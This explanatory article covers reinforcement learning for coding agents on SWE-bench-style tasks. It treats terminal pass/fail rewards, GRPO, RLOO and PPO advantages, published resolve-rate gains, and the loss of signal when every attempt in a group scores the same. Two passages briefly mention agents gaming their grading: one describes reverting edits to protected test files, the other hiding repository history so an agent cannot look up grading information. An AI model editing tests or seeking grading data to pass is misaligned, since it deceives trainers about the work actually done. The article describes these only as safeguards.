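# Why reinforcement learning on coding agents stalls or collapses when the only reward comes at the end

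## How a coding agent is trained on the tests it passes

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software project by using tools to search, open and edit files and to run commands. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For agents that fix bugs, the score usually comes from the project's own tests, and it comes only once, after the agent has finished.

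Researchers call the model in training the *policy* because it assigns a probability to each possible next action. A *turn* is one model output (some reasoning and a tool call) together with the environment's reply. An *attempt*, also called a trajectory, rollout or episode, is a complete run on a task, from the issue text to the submitted patch.

### One attempt, from issue to score

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual format for these tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran each task's tests before and after the developers' fix. A *fail-to-pass* test fails before the fix and passes after it, so it checks whether the bug is fixed. A *pass-to-pass* test passes both times, so it checks whether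 a patch has broken existing behaviour. Every task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and a median of 51 further tests check existing behaviour. SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that, according to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), has cleaner issue descriptions and more reliable tests. Most papers report the *resolve rate* on this subset, which is the share of tasks whose final patch passes all required tests.

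*Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025) describes training an open model of 72 billion parameters on tasks of this kind, and prints one in full. In it, a user of the Python library DeepChem reported that a dataset gave the wrong shape after an update. The user's script built ten rows, dropped one and stored the result. The stored data had nine rows, but the function `get_shape()` still returned ten. The user thought the fix was probably simple.

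The agent starts with that issue text and a sandbox, an isolated copy of the repository as it stood before the fix. It sees neither the developers' patch nor the test that will decide its score. In each turn it writes some reasoning and exactly one command, either an ordinary shell command or a special one for searching, opening or editing a file. The instructions that Golubev and colleagues give the model suggest that it explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source, rerun the script, and think about edge cases. On the DeepChem task, an agent following this advice would run the user's script and get ten rows, search for the functions the issue names, read them, and notice that `get_shape()` relies on a stored record of the data's shape, which the update leaves out of date. The developers fixed this by adding one line to the update function, `self.legacy_metadata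 = True`, which stops `get_shape()` from relying on that record. After making a working edit, the agent would rerun the script, see nine rows, and end the attempt with the `submit` command.

An evaluation program now applies the agent's patch to a copy of the repository and runs the tests. The DeepChem task has one fail-to-pass test, which builds ten rows, drops one and checks that nine remain. It has no pass-to-pass tests, so a patch that passed this test but broke something else in the library would still count as a success.

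The agent gets a *binary terminal reward*: a single score at the end of the attempt, 1 if all required tests pass and 0 otherwise. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a partial fix, a fix that breaks another feature and an attempt with no valid patch all count equally as failures.

DeepChem is a short example. The codebases in SWE-bench average 438,000 lines, of which the developers' fix touches about 33, and finding those lines takes up much of an attempt. In *SWE-MILE*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with five tools (`search`, `read_file`, `edit_file`, `execute_bash` and `submit`) and allowed up to 200 turns. In one training run, 9,600 attempts took 455,362 turns, or about 47 each. Their software also rejects and reverts any change to the protected test files, which prevents the most obvious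 shortcut of editing the tests to make them pass.

Trainers use test outcomes because they don't depend on personal judgment, and anyone who applies the same patch and runs the same tests gets the same result. This requires tests that behave the same way every time, so Golubev and colleagues ran their candidate tasks' tests 50 times and discarded the tasks with inconsistent results.

### From scores to an update

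In each training iteration, the trainer picks some tasks, lets the current policy make several attempts at each, scores the attempts with the tests, and updates the policy to make the better ones more probable. The attempts at one task form a *group*. They start from the same issue text but diverge because the model draws its words at random from its probabilities. In their first training stage, Golubev and colleagues sampled 10 attempts on each of 300 tasks per iteration, or 3,000 complete repair sessions before each round of updates. Cui and colleagues sampled 16 attempts per task.

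The policy gradient turns those scores into a change of parameters. In one line:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · ∇ log π(τ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and J(θ) for the average reward the policy earns. The symbol ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to move θ so that the quantity after it rises fastest. τ is one attempt, R(τ) is its reward, and π(τ) is the probability that the policy, with its current parameters, gives to everything the model wrote in that attempt. E is the average over attempts sampled from the policy. For each attempt, the formula takes the parameter change that would make the attempt more probable and weights it by the attempt's reward.

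The formula comes from differentiating the average reward J, which is the sum over all possible attempts of each attempt's probability times its reward. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J is also a sum weighted by the probability of each attempt. This makes it an average, which a trainer can estimate by running the agent. The estimate doesn't require differentiating the test suite, so a pass or fail result can train the model.

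The model writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, so log π(τ) is the sum of the log-probabilities of those tokens. The record of an attempt also contains file contents, error messages and test logs. Because the environment produced this text, trainers mask it out of the loss, the quantity that the optimiser minimises, as *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) describes. Without the mask, a successful attempt would also teach the model to produce the text of log files.

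### Baseline and advantage

With rewards of 1 and 0, the formula above has two weaknesses. Failed attempts carry a weight of zero, so they teach nothing, and the estimate swings widely from one batch to the next. The standard cure is to subtract a *baseline* b from the reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ (R(τ) − b) · ∇ log π(τ) ]

The *advantage*, R(τ) − b, is how much better the attempt did than the baseline. The update makes the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the change is larger when the advantage is further from zero. Subtracting b leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the attempt. The probabilities of all possible attempts always sum to one, so the average of ∇ log π(τ) is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero. According to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), the best baseline is the expected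 reward on that particular task. No one knows that number in advance, and much of the difference between the common algorithms is in how they estimate it.

RLOO (short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, after the basic policy-gradient algorithm) uses the other attempts in the group. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied it to language models. In a group of G attempts, attempt i gets

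Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other attempts' rewards) / (G − 1)

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the mean μ of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Including the attempt's own reward in the group mean does no harm, although it seems to break the rule that the baseline must not depend on the attempt. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that Rᵢ − μ is exactly (G − 1)/G times the RLOO advantage, and the learning rate absorbs this constant factor. Dividing by σ is thus the only step that changes what the algorithm optimises.

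Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at one task and one of them passes. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. For binary rewards with k successes in G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √7/8, or about 0.33. GRPO gives the success (1 − 0.125)/0.33, about +2.65, and each failure (0 − 0.125)/0.33, about −0.38. RLOO compares the success with seven zeros, which gives +1, and each failure with six zeros and a one, which gives −1/7, about −0.14. Under both rules, the seven negative values add up to the same magnitude as the positive one. The table compares this group with one that splits evenly between passes and failures.

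| Advantage | One success in eight | Four successes in eight |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, each success | +2.65 | +1.00 |
| GRPO, each failure | −0.38 | −1.00 |
| RLOO, each success | +1.00 | +0.57 |
| RLOO, each failure | −0.14 | −0.57 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick do. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G, gives about +2.47 for the lone success and −0.35 for each of the seven failures.

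Both rules reward a rare success more than a common one, and GRPO does so more steeply: 2.65 times the weight of a success in an even split, against 1.75 times for RLOO. Whether that is desirable is a matter of dispute. Bay and Yearick show that without the division the update climbs the plain success rate p, while with it, in large groups, the update climbs 2 arcsin √p, a curve that is steepest near 0 and near 1. Critics call this a bias towards very hard and very easy tasks. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the other side: a hard task on which a single attempt got through may be exactly where the model has most to learn. (If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero under either rule.)

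### PPO: a critic and a limit on each step

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older than both. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed it on simulated robots and video games in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). GRPO kept one of PPO's two parts.

The part GRPO kept is a limit on each update. Sampling attempts is expensive, so trainers like to take several gradient steps on the same batch, but after the first step the policy is no longer the one that produced the data. PPO tracks the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

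min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ inside the given range and ε is typically 0.2. Take a token with a positive advantage. Once it has become 20 percent more probable than it was at sampling time, the objective goes flat and the push stops. A token with a negative advantage gets the same treatment on the way down. Schulman and colleagues tested the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. With the clip at 0.2 the average was 0.82; with no limit of any kind it was −0.39, worse than random.

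The part GRPO dropped is the *critic*, a second model trained to predict the future reward from the current state. Write V(t) for its prediction after everything that has happened up to step t. For an attempt with only a terminal reward R, the simplest PPO advantage is

A(t) = R − V(t)

Most implementations use generalized advantage estimation, which blends the actual outcome with the step-to-step changes in the critic's prediction. With or without it, different tokens can get different advantages, whereas the basic forms of RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same one. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for not using a critic. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation, and it is hard to train to be accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score.

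Language models may not need all of PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the clip took effect less than 5 percent of the time when they trained chat models on human preferences, and that removing it made no meaningful difference. But they scored single replies from well-prepared models, so the result may not hold for attempts that run to a hundred turns.

### One number for the whole attempt

In the standard set-up for coding agents, GRPO or RLOO computes one advantage per attempt and assigns it to every token the model wrote in that attempt. Golubev and colleagues do this with a variant of GRPO called DAPO, and Cui and colleagues use the shared RLOO value as the starting point for a finer scheme. Before any reinforcement learning, the 9-billion-parameter model of Cui and colleagues wrote about 47,000 tokens over 80 turns in an average attempt on SWE-bench Verified. If an attempt like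 that were the one success in eight, GRPO would assign +2.65 to all 47,000 tokens, so the edit that fixed the bug would get the same value as every fruitless search before it, making the signal noisy.

Trainers often modify the 1-or-0 reward slightly. Golubev and colleagues, for example, subtract a penalty that starts at the tenth turn and grows to a full point at the turn limit, so a correct patch submitted on the last permitted turn scores 0, the same as a quick failure. The method is otherwise the same. The model makes a group of attempts, a test suite checks them, and each attempt's single reward is applied to everything the model wrote in it. People who train coding agents this way commonly complain that the gains are often small and the training is often unstable.

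## How much reinforcement learning has added to coding agents

In published results, training coding agents on a single final score has raised their resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified by about 2 to 20 points. The largest gains came in 2025, when the starting models solved about a fifth of the benchmark. Most 2026 runs started with models that already solved more than half of it, and these runs added 2 to 10 points. Whether a small gain amounts to a stall depends on the starting model, the training tasks and the compute used.

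### Two runs from 2025

Golubev and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that solved 11.4 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Many of its failures had little to do with programming, such as writing commands that the surrounding software could not parse or putting several commands into a turn that allowed one. So before any reinforcement learning, they ran the model ten times on each of 7,249 training tasks, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them, leaving out the turns with malformed commands. That raised the score to 20.5 percent.

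Reinforcement learning then added 18.5 points in two stages. The first stage allowed 40 turns per attempt and a context (the text the model can take in at once) of 65,000 tokens, and raised the score to 35.7 percent. The second doubled both limits and dropped the tasks that the model usually solved or had never solved, leaving 2,028 tasks. It raised the score to 39.0 percent. Together, the stages took more than 100 iterations on a cluster of 128 Nvidia H200 processors.

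These scores are averages of ten runs with a standard error of half a point or less, so the overall gain is solid. The second stage looks weaker on GitHub issues from May and June that were not in the training set, which Golubev and colleagues also tested. The agent solved 36.5 percent of the May issues and 31.2 percent of the June issues after the first stage, and 35.0 and 31.7 percent after the second, which is no clear change. In the benchmark test, the final model also had twice as much context as the first-stage model, which may explain some of its 3.3-point lead. Given ten tries per task, the final model solved 58.4 percent of the benchmark at least once, so for about a fifth of the tasks it could find a fix, but not reliably.

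Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning run that started from Qwen3-32B with no fine-tuning beforehand. The model trained on 4,500 problems from R2E-Gym, a collection of real repositories with runnable tests. The reward was binary and based on only a selected sample of the tests, with a five-minute time limit. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42.2 percent in 200 training steps. Each step used 512 attempts, eight on each of 64 tasks, for a total of about 100,000. The run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors.

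The same team also reports what did not work. They fine-tuned four versions of Qwen3-32B on attempts by Claude Sonnet models and then applied reinforcement learning, but none had improved after 100 iterations. Training on two other task collections, SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, brought little improvement, often with a high share of tasks that no attempt solved. Training with the model's reasoning mode switched off also brought little improvement. With the same base model, the team gained 19 points or almost nothing, depending on the tasks and the preparation.

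The two projects used different models and different tasks, so comparing them can't show whether fine-tuning on a model's own successes prepares it for reinforcement learning better than imitating a stronger model does. Small gains also occurred without either kind of preparation. Golubev and colleagues list a 14-billion-parameter agent, SkyRL-Agent, whose score rose only from 18.0 to 21.6 percent.

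### Starting from stronger models

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) documents every stage of a training pipeline that started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open mixture-of-experts model that uses only 12 billion of its 106 billion parameters for each token. The team first fine-tuned the model on 9 million examples, about 549,000 of them coding-agent attempts, and then ran four stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, short programs, instruction following and general tool use. The resulting model solved 65.6 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50.6 percent for the finished version trained by the base model's own developer.

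The next stage trained the model as a coding agent on about 4,000 tasks, using GRPO and a binary reward at the end of each attempt. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 65.6 to 67.8 percent, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 38.8 to 40.2 percent. Two more stages followed, one on web search and one on the quality of open-ended answers, and the finished model's SWE-bench Verified score was back at 65.6 percent. Chang and colleagues did not run the benchmark between these two stages, so they cannot say which one lowered the score.

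The 2.2 points are 11 tasks out of 500. Golubev and colleagues' standard errors imply that single runs of the same agent commonly differ by a point or two, so chance may account for part of both the rise and the fall. Chang and colleagues trained for as long as their compute allowed, not until the score levelled off, and left about 10,000 available tasks unused. Their result shows that a short run can add little to a well-prepared model and that later training can easily undo the gain. It is weaker evidence of where a long run would end.

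*LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) got more from the same kind of reward. The Huawei team trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, inside existing coding products. Each product has its own *harness*, the program that supplies the model's instructions and tools and shortens the conversation when it grows too long. If the trainer rebuilds an attempt from the shortened conversation, it may compute probabilities for text that the model never wrote, so the team records the tokens and their probabilities as the model produces them. They also give zero weight to attempts that crash for technical reasons, and hide the repository's history so that the agent cannot look up grading information.

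Their algorithm, GSPO, resembles GRPO but applies the clip to one ratio for the whole attempt:

ρ(τ) = ( π_new(τ) / π_old(τ) )^(1/n)

where π_old is the policy that produced the attempt, π_new is the policy now in training, and n is the number of tokens the model wrote. The root turns the ratio into an average per token, so that a long attempt doesn't hit the limit merely because it is long. On SWE-bench Verified the model rose from 64.0 to 70.4 percent in the OpenHands harness, from 62.4 to 68.2 in Claude Code, and from 57.2 to 66.6 in OpenCode.

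Plain GRPO raised the score of Cui and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model from 53.6 to 58.2 percent after training on 1,952 tasks. The table compares these results. Its last column gives the share of each model's failures that training removed, because a model at 65 percent has less room to improve than one at 20 percent.

| Starting model | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) | Gain in points | Failures removed |
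|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (SkyRL-Agent) | 18.0 | 21.6 | 3.6 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, after fine-tuning | 20.5 | 39.0 | 18.5 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23 | 42.2 | 19 | 25% |
| 9-billion-parameter model, plain GRPO | 53.6 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in OpenCode | 57.2 | 66.6 | 9.4 | 22% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in Claude Code | 62.4 | 68.2 | 5.8 | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B in OpenHands | 64.0 | 70.4 | 6.4 | 18% |
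| GLM-4.5-Air, Amazon's training | 65.6 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 6% |

By this measure, the Huawei results come close to the well-known results of 2025. They may be better than they look, because the tasks a strong model still fails are presumably the hard ones.

Companies that sell coding models report higher scores but seldom separate the contribution of reinforcement learning. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 79.6 percent on SWE-bench Verified for a model from Kuaishou, the Chinese video company. Its developers used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train a specialist in each of five domains, then trained a single model to reproduce all five. According to *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the successor ranks second only to Claude Opus 4.8 on repository work. Its developers believe that training infrastructure limits coding agents more than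 model size does, and they list credit assignment over long attempts among the areas they still want to improve.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the makers of the code editor Cursor, reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on the company's own benchmark, up from 44.2 percent for the previous version, and 61.7 percent on Terminal-Bench, up from 47.9 percent. Cursor built the model by applying further pretraining and reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, an open model, and credits the two together for the improvement over that base.

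None of the scores in the table is near the limit of the benchmark. Among the proprietary models Cui and colleagues list, Claude Opus 4.6 solves 80.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 88.6 percent and Claude Opus 5 96.0 percent. A run that levels off at 40 or 70 percent is therefore limited by its starting model, budget and data. But the frontier scores don't prove that a terminal reward is enough to get past those levels, because they reflect everything that went into those models, including pretraining.

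### Gains that carry over to other benchmarks

A higher score on SWE-bench Verified could mean that a model has become a better programmer, or only that it has learned the conventions of one kind of task. To tell these apart, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained one model once and tested it on six benchmarks. They work at Surge AI, which supplies training data, and the 1,700 training tasks came from its collections. Experts wrote the tasks, of which 1,000 required a change to a repository and 700 required some result in a command-line environment.

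The starting model, Kimi K2.7 Code, has a trillion parameters, far more than the models in most public studies. Mehta and colleagues kept its weights fixed and used LoRA to train a small set of added weights. They made one pass through the tasks with GSPO on 64 H200 processors, in 108 rounds of 128 attempts each. The total was about 14,000 attempts, a seventh as many as in the 2025 run on Qwen3-32B.

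The reward still came only at the end, but it gave partial credit. It was the share of the requested checks that the result passed, or zero if a repository patch broke any existing test.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder repository issues) | 731 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| DeepSWE (new features; unrelated to the agent of that name) | 113 | 31.0 | 43.4 |
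| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4 | 82.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (a revision of version 3) | 66 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon (whole systems, built over hours) | 20 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

The last four results in such a table deserve some caution because several test sets are small. On SWE-Marathon, the model went from solving one task to solving five. Each trained score comes from a single run, and two of the baselines are public figures measured by other evaluators. The public baseline makes the DeepSWE gain conservative, since the untrained model scored only 26.5 percent in the researchers' own run. When the researchers pooled the independent test sets, the improvement was far larger than chance would produce (p < 0.001). It also held on the benchmarks released after they had collected the training tasks, and on the two that ran in harnesses not used in training.

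The trained model also took fewer agent steps. On DeepSWE its median attempt lasted 98 steps, compared with 150 before training, and on Terminal-Bench 3 the median was 78 steps instead of 102.

Mehta and colleagues compared the two models' attempts at the same tasks to find out what had changed. Most of the untrained model's failures on DeepSWE were near misses. The median failed attempt passed 86 percent of the tests for the new feature, and 84 percent of failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. In one task, the specification had 20 requirements and called for a piece of web-server code with two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The untrained model wrote both as free-standing functions, so it passed 121 of 137 tests and failed the 16 that called them as methods. The trained model wrote them as methods and passed every test. In other pairs of attempts, the untrained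 model tested only the cases its own code already handled, or deleted components it was supposed to preserve.

These are failures of thoroughness. A reward that counts requirements is directly relevant to them, because a model that already builds most of a feature can get a higher reward by finishing it. But with only one training run, nobody can say how much of the gain came from partial credit, the expert-written tasks, or the strength of the starting model.

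### What the trained models do better

A resolve rate doesn't show which decisions improved. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines this with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. In its main coding test, DeepCoder-MT, the model gets a self-contained programming problem, submits a complete program, sees the unit-test results, and may revise the program, for at most ten turns. Unlike repository work, the test has no codebase to search and no files to locate. The other main tests were FrozenLake (crossing a grid without falling into holes), BFCL (calling software tools) and InterCode-SQL (querying databases).

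Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of K independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most T turns. With enough turns, the GRPO-trained models beat their base models on this measure at every K up to 128. This matters because earlier work on single-answer problems had suggested that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find with many tries.

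The trained model's lead depended on the turn limit. On DeepCoder-MT with eight attempts, the trained 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 66.5 percent of problems at the full ten turns, compared with 56.8 percent for the base model. At a quarter of that limit, the trained model fell behind, with 31.5 percent to the base model's 42.8 percent. The problems were still solvable under short limits, since a model can in principle write a correct program in the first turn.

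Zhu and colleagues then compared the models' individual decisions. They collected an equal number of intermediate states from each model's attempts, had each model propose 16 next actions from every state, and scored each proposed program by the share of unit tests it passed. The trained 4-billion-parameter model had the better average score in only 46.8 percent of the DeepCoder-MT states. On FrozenLake, where a program can compute the exact value of every move, its average was better in 42.8 percent of states.

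The trained model did have an advantage after mistakes. To create them, the researchers had a smaller model alter the code at a random point and kept the cases where the altered program passed fewer tests. From these states, the trained model chose the better next action 67.3 percent of the time. It solved the problem in 38.5 percent of cases, against 22.9 percent for the base model. Its advantage also appeared only in the later turns of an attempt.

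The gap between performance on whole attempts and on single steps grew during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the attempt-level reward rose by 0.331, while the average score of single steps, measured on a fixed set of 512 states, fell by 0.097. One plausible reason is that the reward does not penalize extra submissions. A model with ten submissions can send a rough draft first and repair it when the test results come back, and scoring each draft by the tests it passes would count this sensible strategy as a decline. The fixed states also came from the base model's attempts, so the trained model may rarely enter some of them. The lower single-step scores still matter to anyone who runs the agent with few turns or where a bad action is hard to reverse.

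### How small changes add up over an attempt

Zhu and colleagues studied how a model can get better at whole attempts without getting better at most steps, mainly by analyzing action probabilities on Terminal-Bench. They first measured how improbable each model's actions were under the base model, using the negative log-likelihood, which is higher for less probable text. The average was 12.20 for the trained model's actions and 10.25 for the base model's own. The two distributions overlapped heavily, so the base model might also have taken most of the trained model's actions.

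Next they compared whole attempts, with a log-likelihood ratio that adds up over the turns:

LLR(τ) = Σₜ [ log π_RL(rₜ | hₜ) − log π_base(rₜ | hₜ) ]

Here rₜ is everything the model wrote in turn t, including its reasoning, and hₜ is everything that came before. A positive value means the attempt is more probable under the trained policy. Successful attempts reached about 228 for the trained model and about 26 for the base model.

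The two results fit together because small differences per turn compound. If each turn is twice as probable under one policy as under the other, a sequence of 50 such turns is about 10¹⁵ times as probable. The base model could therefore produce nearly every step of a good attempt but almost never produce them all in a row. Some of the gap is expected, because text sampled from a model tends to be more probable under that model than under a different one, so the evidence is the gap's size rather than its sign. Length is not the main cause, since a difference of 185.9 remained when Zhu and colleagues paired attempts of similar length at the same task.

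### Better step signals and varied turn limits

A single final reward may not improve individual steps, so Zhu and colleagues tested rewards for each step on two tasks. On FrozenLake, they rewarded every move by its exact value, and the trained model kept its lead under tight turn limits. GiGPO, a method that compares the outcomes of different actions taken from the same state, did nearly as well there. On BFCL, where no program can compute the exact value of a tool call, GiGPO and PPO performed about the same as plain GRPO. They also had a strong language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rate each action from 0 to 10, but its ratings did not help consistently across the tasks. Feedback on individual steps helped when it was accurate, and accurate feedback was available mainly in FrozenLake, a toy environment.

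Their alternative, BudgetMix RL, keeps the reward unchanged and varies the turn limit. For each group, the trainer picks a limit at random from ten values between 10 and 100 percent of the maximum and tells the model how many turns it has. An attempt that runs out of turns scores zero. Because a long series of repairs may not fit within the limit, the reward depends more on the quality of the model's early actions. The table shows the percentage of DeepCoder-MT problems that the 8-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

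| Share of the ten-turn limit | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.8 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| GRPO with a fixed limit | 31.5 | 54.5 | 60.8 | 66.5 |
| GRPO with BudgetMix | 45.5 | 59.8 | 64.6 | 66.8 |

On average across all four tasks and three algorithms, BudgetMix beat fixed-limit training by 7.5 points at a quarter of the turn limit, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and about 1 at the full limit. It also stopped the decline in step quality during training.

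The evidence on whether reinforcement learning makes repository agents take more turns is mixed. The model that Cui and colleagues trained with GRPO used 114 turns per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, up from about 80, while the much larger model that Mehta and colleagues trained with partial credit needed fewer steps than before. Zhu and colleagues found the same dependence on turn limits in Terminal-Bench, the closest of their tests to real engineering work, but they did not try BudgetMix on repository tasks.

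## When every attempt at a task gets the same score

GRPO and RLOO learn by comparing attempts at the same task, so if every attempt in a group gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that group. With a binary reward, this happens whenever all the attempts pass or all of them fail, which is often the case on hard repair tasks.

### How often groups come out uniform

Suppose each attempt at a task passes with probability p, independently of the others, and the trainer samples G attempts. All of them pass with probability p^G and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so

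P(uniform group) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that one attempt passes | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 5% | 81% | 66% | 44% |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 44% |

A policy that fixes a bug one time in twenty gets no signal from two thirds of its groups of eight attempts. The last row matches the second because a task the policy almost always passes gives as little signal as one it almost always fails.

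When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so the numerator of the GRPO advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so trainers add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero. RLOO's advantages are zero too, because it subtracts the average of the other rewards, which is the same number. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* that a group of failed coding attempts therefore contributes no gradient, even if one attempt found the right file and another never left the wrong directory. PPO's advantages on a failed group can be negative because its baseline comes from a critic, but they mostly discourage what the agent did without indicating what would work.

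Attempts that all get the same score still use compute. *Sandman* (2026) describes a sandbox service for agent training in which each attempt needs one sandbox to run the agent and a second to grade the patch. Cui and colleagues measured 5.6 seconds of text generation per turn, or more than four minutes for a 47-turn attempt. A group of 16 attempts with the same score therefore uses about 70 minutes of generation, added across the attempts, and 32 sandboxes.

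The formula describes a single task, but a training set contains easy and hard ones. Because p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex in p, tasks with widely different pass rates produce more uniform groups than equally hard tasks with the same average pass rate. *SWE-growth* (2026), which trains a coding agent with help from a stronger teacher model, reports that 49.4 percent of groups were mixed with four attempts per task and 55.3 percent with eight. If every task had been equally hard, the first figure would imply a pass rate of about 16 percent (or 84 percent), and the mixed share with eight attempts would have been about 74 percent. The smaller increase means that many of the tasks must have been nearly certain failures or passes.

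In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that their first serious run, on a task beyond the base model's ability, had a reward of exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Training can also stall later. As the policy improves, it passes every attempt at more tasks while still failing every attempt at the hardest ones. This leaves fewer tasks with the mixed scores it can learn from, and the reward curve flattens as if training had converged. The loss curve is not a reliable way to detect this, because a penalty for drifting away from the starting model can keep the loss changing after the reward signal has gone. Verma recommends logging the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score, with all-pass and all-fail groups counted separately.

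A model can still learn when a high share of training steps contribute nothing. A 32-billion-parameter model training on hard competition mathematics showed zero reward and zero loss on 70 percent of steps. Verma was ready to stop the run, but the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

### Throwing uniform groups away

The usual response is to discard groups in which every attempt got the same score, and to sample more tasks until the batch contains only mixed groups. DAPO, the GRPO variant that Golubev and colleagues used, includes this step, called dynamic sampling. Discarding the uniform groups loses no gradient, because they had none, but replacing them takes a lot of extra sampling.

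*ReToolSQL* (2026) trains a model to write database queries. For every place in the batch, the trainer draws 12 candidate tasks and samples 16 answers to each, 192 in all. It then keeps groups with mixed scores until the batch is full and leaves any remaining places empty. Checking the rewards first avoids a compute-heavy training pass on groups whose answers all scored the same, but the sampling has already happened. That much sampling is manageable for short database queries, but at 47 turns per attempt, 192 repair sessions would take about 9,000 turns.

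Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, train two Xiaomi models with 310 billion and 1.02 trillion parameters. They keep only groups with mixed scores, even though this discards attempts they have already run. Their largest runs use 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks per update, or about 25,000 attempts. Both sides of their main comparison use the filter, so the comparison does not measure how much filtering helps.

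A trainer can instead keep retrying the same task. *GDEPO* (2026) describes sampling again until one correct answer appears or the number of rounds reaches a cap. At a pass rate of p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, which is 20 at 5 percent and 100 at 1 percent. Some methods also show the agent its earlier failure before it retries. *Orchard* (2026) applies a similar idea to software tasks. Its trainer generates attempts in small batches and stops once it can assemble a group of fixed size whose share of passes falls in a target range. This takes few attempts when the policy's pass rate is near that range, and many when the policy almost always passes or almost always fails. But the group's mean reflects the chosen mix rather than the policy's real pass rate, so the update no longer estimates the plain gradient of the resolve rate.

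Filtering alone leaves the hardest tasks unlearned, because it drops every task the policy cannot yet solve, however many times the trainer samples it. Golubev and colleagues did this explicitly in their second stage, removing the tasks their model had never solved. Some unsolved tasks may still be learnable. In *SWE-growth*, with eight attempts per task, the student failed every time and the teacher succeeded at least half the time on 22.8 percent of all tasks, or about half of the uniform groups. *SWE-growth* uses supervised fine-tuning for these tasks.

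It is harder to establish whether failed groups do lasting harm. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that, across checkpoints of two GRPO variants, performance was lower when more problems had no correct attempt. But a weaker model also fails more problems, so the correlation doesn't show that failed groups caused the lower performance. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which trained on operations research (planning and optimisation problems), compared three special treatments for zero-advantage groups with ordinary group-mean GRPO over 200 updates. It kept the ordinary version and graded the failures by severity instead.

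### Choosing the tasks

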